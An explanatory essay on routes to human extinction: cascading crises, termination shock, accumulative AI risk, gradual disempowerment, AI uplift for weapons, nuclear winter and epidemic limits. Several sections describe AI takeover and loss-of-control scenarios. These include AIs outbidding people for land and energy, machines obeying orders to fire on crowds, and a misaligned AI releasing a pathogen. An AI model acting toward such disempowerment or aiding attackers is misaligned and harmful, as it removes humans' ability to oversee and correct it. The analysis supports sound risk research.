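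COVID-19 is a recent example of a cascade. The trigger was a virus that passed to humans, but Lawrence and colleagues argue that it could become a pandemic only because of existing stresses, including closer contact between people and animals, fast worldwide transport and poor healthcare facilities. Airlines carried about 4 billion passengers in 2019, twice as many as in 2000. The disease overwhelmed hospitals, and the measures to contain it disrupted work, schooling and trade. When the emergency ended, health systems largely returned to their old state, but with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines. On this account, the world is now more vulnerable to the next pandemic.

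The same events also show that a cascade can stop. The pandemic is the best recent example of a worldwide cascade, and it did not come close to bringing down civilisation. It killed well under 1% of humanity, scientists produced vaccines within a year, and food and electricity supplies kept working in most places. A deadlier virus would have been a much harder test, because people who are afraid of dying may not go to work at a power station.

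### Boring apocalypses

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), a reprint of a 2018 paper, argues that people who want to prevent extinction may be looking for the wrong things. The three legal scholars accept that one enormous hazard would be enough to cause extinction, but they deny that one is necessary. They point out that past civilisations often declined slowly, through many interacting problems, and that a small outside shock could topple one that was already weak. They think researchers neglect collapses of this kind because they are boring compared with an asteroid or a robot army.

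They summarise the idea in a formula:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Baum applies the same three terms, hazard, vulnerability and exposure, to natural hazards. A badly built house in an earthquake zone, for example, is both exposed and vulnerable. Because the terms multiply, doubling both vulnerability and exposure would quadruple the risk even if the hazard stayed the same. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula is useful for thinking about risk but can't produce an estimate.

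Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some result from doing nothing, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes. Others are side effects of something useful. For example, computers all over the world use the same chips, so a security flaw in one design can affect a large share of them. People create some vulnerabilities deliberately. The United States keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack because it believes this deters enemies, even though its warning systems can be wrong.

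A practical advantage of this way of thinking is that people can reduce a vulnerability without knowing which disaster is coming. Stored food would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease. Many of the catastrophes that researchers study would damage the food system in particular, as *What could go wrong?* notes, so making it sturdier might help with many of them.

Liu and colleagues concede that no amount of preparation would matter if a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable. The same might be true of a superintelligence that could get around whatever defences people had built. They agree that superhuman AI could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but argue that researchers concentrate on it and pay too little attention to what weaker AI might do in combination with other problems.

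History also supports only part of the case that slow collapse is a main route to extinction. It is good evidence that complicated societies can fall slowly and for many reasons. But every one of those societies left survivors or neighbours, often in large numbers, so a slow collapse that ended in human extinction would be unprecedented.

### The double catastrophe

Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra have worked out one combination in more detail. In their double catastrophe, aircraft are cooling the planet by spraying particles that reflect some sunlight, and then a pandemic stops the flights. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue, perhaps for centuries, to keep the planet cool. The greenhouse gases would still be in the air, and their full effect would return if the flights stopped.

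*What could go wrong?* reports that a panel of 32 scientists put this "termination shock" among 15 neglected global risks. The temperature could rise by several degrees in a short time. Farmers and governments have some chance of adapting to such a change over a century, but much less over a decade or two.

In ordinary times the danger would be fairly small, because everyone would have a strong reason to keep the flights going, and if one country stopped, another could take over. Baum and his colleagues therefore look at disasters that could stop every country at once, such as a pandemic or nuclear war large enough to cause societal collapse. The rapid warming would then hit people who had already lost their governments, trade and much of their food supply. The researchers consider extinction a plausible worst case, though they don't put a probability on it.

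This is the best example of a combined route because each link is specific. The first disaster stops the flights, the heat returns through known physics, and it arrives when people are least able to deal with it. Scientists can calculate how much warming would return under different conditions. The details could also make the outcome milder. After a nuclear war, for instance, smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years. The rebound would then probably come later, when the survivors had either reorganised or run out of food.

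The scenario depends on a technology that nobody yet uses on a large scale. Baum and his colleagues conclude that the decision to start using it should depend on whether climate change without the particles is likelier to cause a global catastrophe than a collapse that interrupts their release. Anyone who studied climate change and pandemics separately would miss this choice.

### Why separate estimates may understate the risk

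Suppose that disasters A and B each have a 10% chance of happening this century. Neither alone could kill everyone, but if both happened, there would be a 10% chance of extinction. Assessing them separately would put the extinction risk at zero. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 1% and the chance of extinction 0.1%. But if A raised the chance of B to 50%, the chance of both would be 5% and the chance of extinction 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that assessing disasters separately can miss a risk entirely and that assuming independence can understate it by a factor of five.

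In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher on collapse, argue that the dominant approach to existential risk is too flawed and risky to rely on, and call for more varied definitions and methods. They report that by December 2021 one large funder, Open Philanthropy, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. They note that not all of the AI money was for existential risk. The figures don't prove a mistake, since a donor who thinks AI is the greatest danger would naturally spend more on it, but they do show how much money depends on the way people divide up the subject.

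The Global Challenges Foundation makes a similar complaint about governments, which have one agency for forests, another for oceans and a third for emissions. It contrasts this with the international warning system for asteroids. In January 2025 astronomers calculated a 1.3% chance that an asteroid roughly 60 metres across would hit the Earth in 2032. This was above an agreed threshold of 1%, so a United Nations office notified every member state. The chance rose to 3.1% and then fell almost to zero. An asteroid of that size could devastate an area up to 80 kilometres from the impact. The possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation could affect several continents, but no comparable system exists for it.

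Divided responsibilities are only part of the reason. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and agree on the odds of impact within weeks. Climate scientists can't do that for an ocean current, so a 1% threshold is of little use there because nobody knows whether the risk has passed it.

Estimating each risk separately can also overstate the total. A careful forecast for nuclear war already includes the famine that might follow, so adding another figure for famine would count the same deaths twice. Some disasters also make others less likely. A long economic depression would reduce pollution, and a collapse that closed chip factories and data centres would probably stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Lowering the risk of collapse can therefore raise the risk from AI, because it gives companies more time to build a dangerous one.

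### Is the theory too vague to test?

A sceptic could fairly say that if everything affects everything else, the theory can explain any crisis afterwards without being able to predict one. Some of the literature is open to this criticism because it counts so much as a risk. *What could go wrong?* cites researchers who compiled 153 possible crises, from broadband failure to nuclear accidents. Liu and colleagues include ageing among humanity's existential vulnerabilities, along with the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone turns it off. The World Economic Forum's 2025 report contains a well-known map of how risks influence one another, which mostly records the beliefs of the roughly 900 experts surveyed for the report, though such maps can look scientific.

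Supporters can reply that they don't treat every danger as equally important. A United Nations study began with 302 hazards and found only ten that seemed especially likely to escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Lawrence and colleagues accept that nobody can predict when and where a trigger will occur, but they say researchers can track and model the stresses. They suggest indicators and data sources for all 14 stresses. Similarly, seismologists can identify a dangerous fault without knowing when the next earthquake will happen.

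This answers the charge of vagueness quite well for the stresses themselves, since temperatures, debts and species losses can all be measured. The link between a rising stress and a worldwide collapse is much harder to check, because there is no record of such collapses comparable to the thousands of earthquakes seismologists can study. Several of these stresses have also grown for decades while people have generally become richer and lived longer. Supporters would say that a system can work well until shortly before it fails. That may be true, but it makes good years useless as evidence, much as MIRI's argument makes an AI's good behavior useless as evidence.

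Lawrence and colleagues say that a stressed system should need more time and money to recover from a shock. This prediction could be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. If health systems recover more slowly from the next pandemic of similar severity to COVID-19, that would be evidence that the stresses matter, but much weaker evidence that humanity was any closer to extinction.

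## The case that AI matters most by worsening other dangers

AI could contribute to human extinction without trying to kill anyone. It could help a terrorist make a pathogen, give leaders less time to think in a nuclear crisis, or weaken a government until it can't cope with a famine. Writers who stress these possibilities reject the choice between AI alone and a combination of catastrophes, because they expect AI to be part of the combination.

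This view is easier to accept than MIRI's because it doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence. It still depends on AI making the other dangers severe enough that they could kill everyone.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh sets out two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. The decisive hypothesis is that catastrophe would come from a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI would leave society too weak to recover from a further shock.

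The decisive hypothesis fits the way some researchers use the word "catastrophe". Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who takes it to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. On that definition, a century of smaller harms would not count, however bad the result. Ord does recognise slow dangers, and describes climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up. Kasirzadeh complains that people seldom think about AI in the same way.

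She also hopes to connect people who worry about existential risk from AI with people who work on its ethical harms, since the two groups tend not to engage with each other's arguments. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about existential risk, said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI's ethical harms. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, harms such as surveillance and misinformation could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

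Kasirzadeh's example, which she calls the perfect storm, is a story set in 2040, and its figures are not forecasts. AI-made fakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

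Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse, and riots follow. Years of fakes have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order, and failures of AI systems in hospitals and communication networks add to the chaos. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

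The story ends before extinction, with recovery extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility. A long blackout would kill many people who depend on hospitals, water pumps and refrigerated food, but hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity. The pathogens, probably the deadliest item in the build-up, play no part in the final sequence. If someone released one while hospitals and vaccine factories had no power, the scenario would come much closer to extinction, though the disease would cause most of the deaths.

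Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without human extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. This connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but much weaker evidence that it would be permanent.

The scenario is also a weak test of the hypothesis, because losing the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. That makes it hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A more convincing scenario would begin with something countries now survive fairly often, such as a banking crisis or a regional war. Kasirzadeh accepts that the idea needs refinement and suggests computer simulations of how AI's effects interact.

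The distinction between decisive and accumulative AI risks already matters for policy. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route and give a clearer reason why people might never recover from it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Voting and choosing what to buy give us some deliberate control, but the need for human work and thought may matter more, though we hardly notice it because it has always been there.

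Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, most wages would disappear, and companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't. A growing share of the economy might then serve AI systems and the companies that run them.

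States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to the spread of schooling and political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and can keep power by sharing the money with the army and other important groups. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less. The machines might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

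Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AIs that wrote, selected and passed on ideas could remove that limit. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later proved easy to push into the same character.

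People might lose influence before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but less guided by human values, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want while humans still appear to be doing it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of the world. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AIs might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or businesses might stop maintaining food supply chains because other customers pay more. Humans could then die out as many animals have, by losing the land they need to other uses.

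Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 5%. People would still have five times today's income, and could feed themselves unless the price of necessities rose more than fivefold. Prices might rise that much, since AI can't make more land, but rapid growth would give people a large margin.

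*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers the hope that, as the economy grows, supporting humans will take only a small share of its resources. The paper treats this as an objection to its premise that AIs have insatiable goals, and concedes that the premise could be false. Like MIRI's argument, the argument for slow extinction is therefore much stronger if AIs have insatiable goals. Competition might have a similar effect even if no AI had such goals, since a company that left good land to people could lose out to one that built data centres on it.

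Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance in 2024, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought this would most likely begin in the 2030s and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. He named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible direct causes. Cribb fears the same things, but Critch expects them to come from automated industries that no longer need people. Critch's estimate is one person's judgement, and it is many times higher than the tournament's forecasts of extinction from all causes.

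The main objection is that people would see their jobs and political influence disappearing long before food ran short, and could respond by taxing AI companies, sharing the proceeds and keeping certain decisions for humans. Governments can also restrain companies, and voters can replace governments that fail to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these checks can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Solving one problem can create another. If a government taxed AI and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. A country that held back from AI to avoid these problems might fall behind those that didn't.

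This is a good answer to anyone who thinks noticing the problem would be enough. It is less persuasive as a reason to think early action would fail, while people still do most of the work and serve in the armies. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe it is currently possible to intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

To act early, people would have to notice that they were losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people had given up their authority. Even for military systems, researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, which makes it hard to measure.

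People may not need to control AI directly to be safe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems. Airline passengers, for instance, can't fly the plane, but they can usually choose where it takes them. This works as long as they have a realistic alternative if the service goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation could keep the legal right and physical means to switch off an AI, yet be unable to do so in practice because it had no other way to provide an essential service.

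Laws might also protect people who had lost their economic importance, as they now protect many people who can't work. *Human-AI Mutualism* argues that such protection would last only if the law could still penalize an AI heavily relative to what the AI could produce. That would be hard if AIs also ran the courts and the police.

### Help for attackers, and faster wars

AI could give someone who already wants to cause mass harm a better chance of succeeding. Researchers call this extra ability "uplift" and can measure it by comparing people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources and tools. The result depends on those people's expertise. A novice might gain knowledge that specialists already have, while a specialist might mainly save time or get help with an unfamiliar field. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a good result on a written task does not prove that someone could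 do the laboratory work.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a short, direct chain in which a capable model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the person uses it, and many people die. Leading AI companies generally test their models for abilities that would help with such weapons, and for advanced hacking and autonomous action.

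In September 2025, Chin wrote that there were not yet any credible claims of AI models suggesting new ways to develop biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since then. Even at the time, the finding was only partly reassuring, because an AI might still help a novice use a known method.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which Sienicki and Sienicki draw, found that AI agents could carry out longer series of actions with less supervision, but were still unreliable on complex tasks. It also found a gap between tests and real use. Tests can overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker, or miss an ability that appears only when someone gives the model better tools. How much AI now helps attackers is therefore very uncertain. Even an unreliable assistant could be useful to a patient attacker who can check its work.

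Whether more biological attacks would raise the risk of extinction depends heavily on how lethal a pathogen could be. Suppose AI made serious biological attacks ten times as common. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the risk would be roughly ten times higher. But if no available pathogen could kill everyone, the extra attacks would cause far more deaths without raising the risk of extinction. AI could then raise that risk only by helping someone make a worse pathogen or by weakening society's defences.

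AI helps defenders too. In computer security, the same abilities that help criminals find a flaw can help a company find and repair it. Sienicki and Sienicki worry that attacks and responses may become so fast that people can't understand an incident before it spreads. A hospital with good security might still have to close if an attack cut off its electricity or water.

In war, AI could do harm even if everyone wanted to avoid escalation. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2020 study by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, on how AI could affect nuclear stability through uncertainty, misperception, competition and shorter decision times. Suppose a warning system reports an attack and a general has ten minutes to check whether it is real. If the enemy's automated weapons could destroy the general's forces in two minutes, the general would be under strong pressure to respond without checking.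 Knowing this, the enemy's leaders would have more reason to strike early.

AI might also make war less likely by detecting false alarms or giving leaders better information. The net effect is hard to predict and depends partly on whether governments use the time AI saves to think more carefully or to act faster. But even if no AI chooses war, people could start one because of how they expect machines, or each other, to react.

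### Seven pathways and the problem of permanence

Sienicki and Sienicki's October 2026 paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, includes both of these dangers among seven pathways to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation:

- dependence on AI in critical infrastructure
- instability in computer networks
- military escalation
- biological and chemical misuse
- economic and logistical disruption
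- political breakdown caused by unreliable information
- concentration of power

They distinguish two ways these failures can combine, through a shared cause or a chain reaction. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on one AI model, a single flaw could disable them together. In a chain reaction, a blackout might stop communications, which would delay repairs and prolong the blackout. The two problems have different remedies, and neither remedy would do much for the other problem. Using several different models would help with the shared flaw, while independent communications would help repair crews during the blackout.

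The expected number of deaths can fail to reflect this danger. Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance of happening and would each kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 20,000 whether they are independent or always happen together, provided that neither makes the other deadlier. But the chance of both happening is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if they always happen together. Because extinction might require several disasters at once, this hundredfold difference could matter more than the expected number of deaths.

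Sienicki and Sienicki ask what would make the losses permanent, whether through extinction, irreversible collapse or irreversible disempowerment. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to establish any of these outcomes. They don't claim that a compound failure is likelier than other routes.

They express the total risk as:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E is at least one of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. The last term covers slow losses of control that involve no such catastrophe. If C had a 10% chance and Q were 99%, catastrophes would contribute 0.1% to the probability of E. If slow losses of control added another 0.2%, the total would be 0.3%. These numbers are invented, and the paper gives no estimates of its own.

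Q can be misleading, because a policy that prevents many disasters can make civilisation look less able to recover without making permanent loss any more likely. Imagine 100 equally likely catastrophes, only one of which would cause permanent loss. A policy that prevented 50 of the others would double the share of catastrophes that cause permanent loss, from 1% to 2%.

A country still in ruins after 50 years might recover in the next 50, so waiting alone can't establish that a loss is permanent. An argument for extinction must also account for the survivors, and the perfect storm scenario doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues better explain why disempowerment could last, because the machines that replaced people in the police and army could also prevent people from regaining power. Their account of how everyone would then die is much less developed.

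It is fair to ask for a complete argument, but the lack of one doesn't show that a danger is small. People had good reason to fear nuclear weapons before anyone had worked out the effects of a nuclear winter. A government deciding whether to limit a dangerous technology may have to act while the last step to extinction is still uncertain, especially if the earlier steps would kill millions of people.

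### Was it the AI or the disease?

Suppose someone uses an AI to design a pathogen, releases it, and everyone dies. People who had warned about AI and people who had warned about biological weapons would both have been right, because the attacker could not have killed everyone without both the AI and the pathogen.

Chin's classification reflects the difficulty by listing the model's capability as the hazard but humans as the source of the risk, because a human chose to misuse the model. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the attack "AI-enabled", since the AI increased what a harmful person could do. They use "AI-driven" when the system's own decisions contribute substantially to the harm, and "sociotechnical" when the harm arises from interactions among people, institutions and machines. They accept that these categories overlap.

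It is most accurate to say that both the AI and the pathogen caused the extinction. The pathogen was sufficient to cause it once released, while the AI was a contributing factor.

Small changes to the story would change the answer. If a misaligned AI had designed and released the disease itself, most people would blame the AI and regard the disease as its weapon. If the attacker would have succeeded a year later without AI, AI affected the date more than the outcome. In Critch's scenario, people might die from pollution from automated factories that nobody had told to harm anyone. Chin notes that when many agents interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

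For someone trying to prevent the attack, the label matters less than the opportunities to stop it. Better safeguards on the model, laboratory checks or a fast public-health response might each have stopped it. But the label does matter in a forecast that gives separate odds for AI and engineered diseases. Without a rule for cases like this, one forecaster may count the attack under AI, another under disease and a third under both, even if all three expect the same thing to happen.

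## Whether nuclear war or a biological weapon could kill everyone

AI might help start a nuclear war or design a disease, but how much that would raise the risk of extinction depends on what those weapons can do.

In 1958 Robert Cutler, an adviser to President Eisenhower, wrote that nobody knew what a large nuclear war would do to the weather, crops or human reproduction, and that such a war might extinguish life on the planet. Robock, Xia and Mian quote his memo in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026) and argue that governments still neglect these effects. Scientists now know much more than Cutler did about the cold and hunger that could follow a war, though they disagree about how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

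### Warheads and treaties

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and due to be dismantled. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including more than 2,000 on high alert. The United States and Russia held about 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China had around 620 and is building more. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

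New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to speak of renewed arms-control dialogue, Lenta.ru reported in *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). According to the Arms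 Control Association, the three countries have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on disarmament.

The size of the arsenals limits how many cities a war could burn. Many earlier studies assumed that countries would use tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than they have today, according to *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress. Without a treaty, the two largest arsenals could legally grow towards those numbers again, though this would take years and a great deal of money.

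### Blast and fallout

The best-known recent estimates of deaths come from a 2022 study by Xia, Robock and others. In the largest war it models, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several allied countries. The explosions kill 360 million people, about one in twenty of the world's population at the time.

That is an average of about 82,000 deaths per warhead. If every stockpiled warhead in the world killed as many people, about 800 million would die, so blast alone would fall far short of causing extinction. The real figure would probably be lower, because the first warheads would already have destroyed the largest cities.

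Fallout is radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion. A bomb that explodes near the ground throws up highly radioactive debris, much of which lands nearby within a day. Finer particles travel further and take longer to fall. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fresh fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about 1% of its level at one hour, and after two weeks about 0.1%. People who could stay under thick cover for those two weeks would avoid most of the danger.

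Some of the radioactive material lasts much longer and would reach every continent. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation of a regional war in which soot carries long-lived radioactive particles around the world, with about 40% of them landing in the Southern Hemisphere. But material spread that widely gives each person a far smaller dose than it would if concentrated near a target. Far from the war, it would be much more likely to cause extra cancers over decades than to kill whole populations.

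### From fires to famine

Smoke could kill many more people than the explosions. Heat from a nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area, and in a city with enough fuel these can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises above the weather, to about 12 kilometres or more, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles, which lifts them further, and winds spread them around the world.

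The soot would then block sunlight, cool the ground, reduce rainfall and damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In a simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%, the climate scientist Joshua Coupe told Eos. In the largest war in the 2022 study, average temperatures over farmland fell by almost 15°C at the coldest point. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now.

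Xia's team fed changes like these into models of crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year:

| Soot in the upper air | Warheads | Size of each | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
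| 37 million tonnes | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia. The study is best known for its estimates of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths. The lower estimate depends on large bombs, since the same number of 15-kiloton weapons would leave fewer than half as many people without food. The higher estimate assumes more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed countries now have deployed, and more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario. The National Academies assumed that countries would hold back half their weapons in case they needed them against another enemy.

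Human decisions affect the figures as much as the weather does. The study assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. It also assumes that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can support and nothing to the rest. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. There would be enough for everyone if people instead ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Such sharing is unlikely after a nuclear war, but hunger on this scale would still be partly a failure of distribution.

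Other omissions make the estimates too low. The models leave out shortages of fertiliser, seeds and labour, the breakdown of transport, fallout, and the extra ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) begins to address the effects of ultraviolet light by studying deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Robock and colleagues think that current models probably underestimate the harm overall. With slightly different assumptions about food, they now put famine deaths after a US–Russian war at about 6 billion.

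### Would the smoke rise high enough?

The main scientific dispute is about the soot. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan use 50 bombs each. They worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire in detail. Earlier studies had simply placed soot in the upper air. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million usually assumed, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

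They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about what soot does once it is there, but disagree about whether it gets there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) traces this disagreement to different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

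A third team found that the effect on climate depends on what burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) modelled individual smoke plumes and then their effect on the climate. ZME Science reported that, in the simulations, fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This suggests that both earlier groups could be right about the fires they assumed.

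Evidence from real fires is hard to use. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose high into the atmosphere and stayed there for months. Xia's team takes this as support for its models, but Reisner's team cites large forest fires for the opposite conclusion. The Canadian and Australian fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the upper air, and the smallest war in the table involves 250 times as much. The cities that burned in the Second World War are also poor guides, because modern buildings contain different materials. The effect of the blast on fires is uncertain too, since it can blow out flames but also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires later.

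Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that since the 1980s university and civilian scientists have tended to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt them. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped these judgements, because a nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. That is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence that the smoke rises. Many of the civilian scientists also have a political aim, disarmament. Wagman's team, which found substantial cooling from dense cities, worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories.

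The National Academies' review did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models, gave no estimate of deaths, and was not asked to consider fallout. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but understand much less about how countries would use the weapons, how cities would burn and how societies would respond. These uncertainties build up from one step to the next. The committee therefore recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

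Both sides can find support in the review. Robock and colleagues quote its warning that nuclear war could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history". Ross describes it as circumspect and says it largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027, the first by the UN in over three decades.

Reisner's result should lower the estimated risk from a small war between India and Pakistan. It is much less reassuring about a war with thousands of larger warheads, which the paper didn't model. Far more cities would burn in such a war, so even if only a small share of the smoke rose high enough, the total could still be large.

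### Who would still have food

This dispute has limited bearing on extinction, because even the pessimistic estimates leave a very large number of people alive. The 2022 study used a population of 6.7 billion. If 5.3 billion starved and another 360 million died in the explosions, about a billion would remain.

Many survivors would live in the Southern Hemisphere. In the study's largest war, Australia could still feed its people, because it relies heavily on wheat, and the kind of wheat in the model tolerated the cooler weather there well. New Zealand also did better than most countries. The oceans would cool more slowly than the land, so the fish catch would fall by less than the harvest. Even in the worst case, India would keep about a third of its usual food supply, while China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99% of theirs.

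Australia might do worse than these results suggest, because its farms depend on imported fuel and machinery, and refugees would probably arrive from hungry countries. But the estimate would have to be enormously wrong for everyone to die. Even if the remaining food fed only a thousandth as many people as in the model, about a million would still survive.

The cold would also be temporary. It would be worst in the first few years and last for about a decade, so a group that survived that period on fish, seaweed, stored grain or a reduced harvest could then grow more food. Researchers therefore usually describe nuclear winter as a threat to civilisation and to billions of lives, without predicting extinction. Whether the survivors could recover from the loss of trade, government and industry is a harder question that can't be answered with physics.

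### Why natural diseases fall short

A contagious disease can spread wherever people travel, and it doesn't require a large stockpile because each infected person produces more of the pathogen. But it would be unlikely to reach everyone.

The simplest mathematical model of an epidemic shows one reason for this. Suppose that nobody is immune, people mix at random and nobody takes precautions. If each early patient infects *R* others, the share of people who never catch the disease, *s*, is given by

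*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*))

When *R* is 3, *s* is about 6%, so almost 500 million people escape infection. When *R* is 10, about 370,000 still do. As more people catch the disease, each new patient meets fewer people who can still be infected, and the epidemic dies out before it reaches everyone. In reality more people would escape, because they would avoid one another and because some communities have little contact with the rest of the world.

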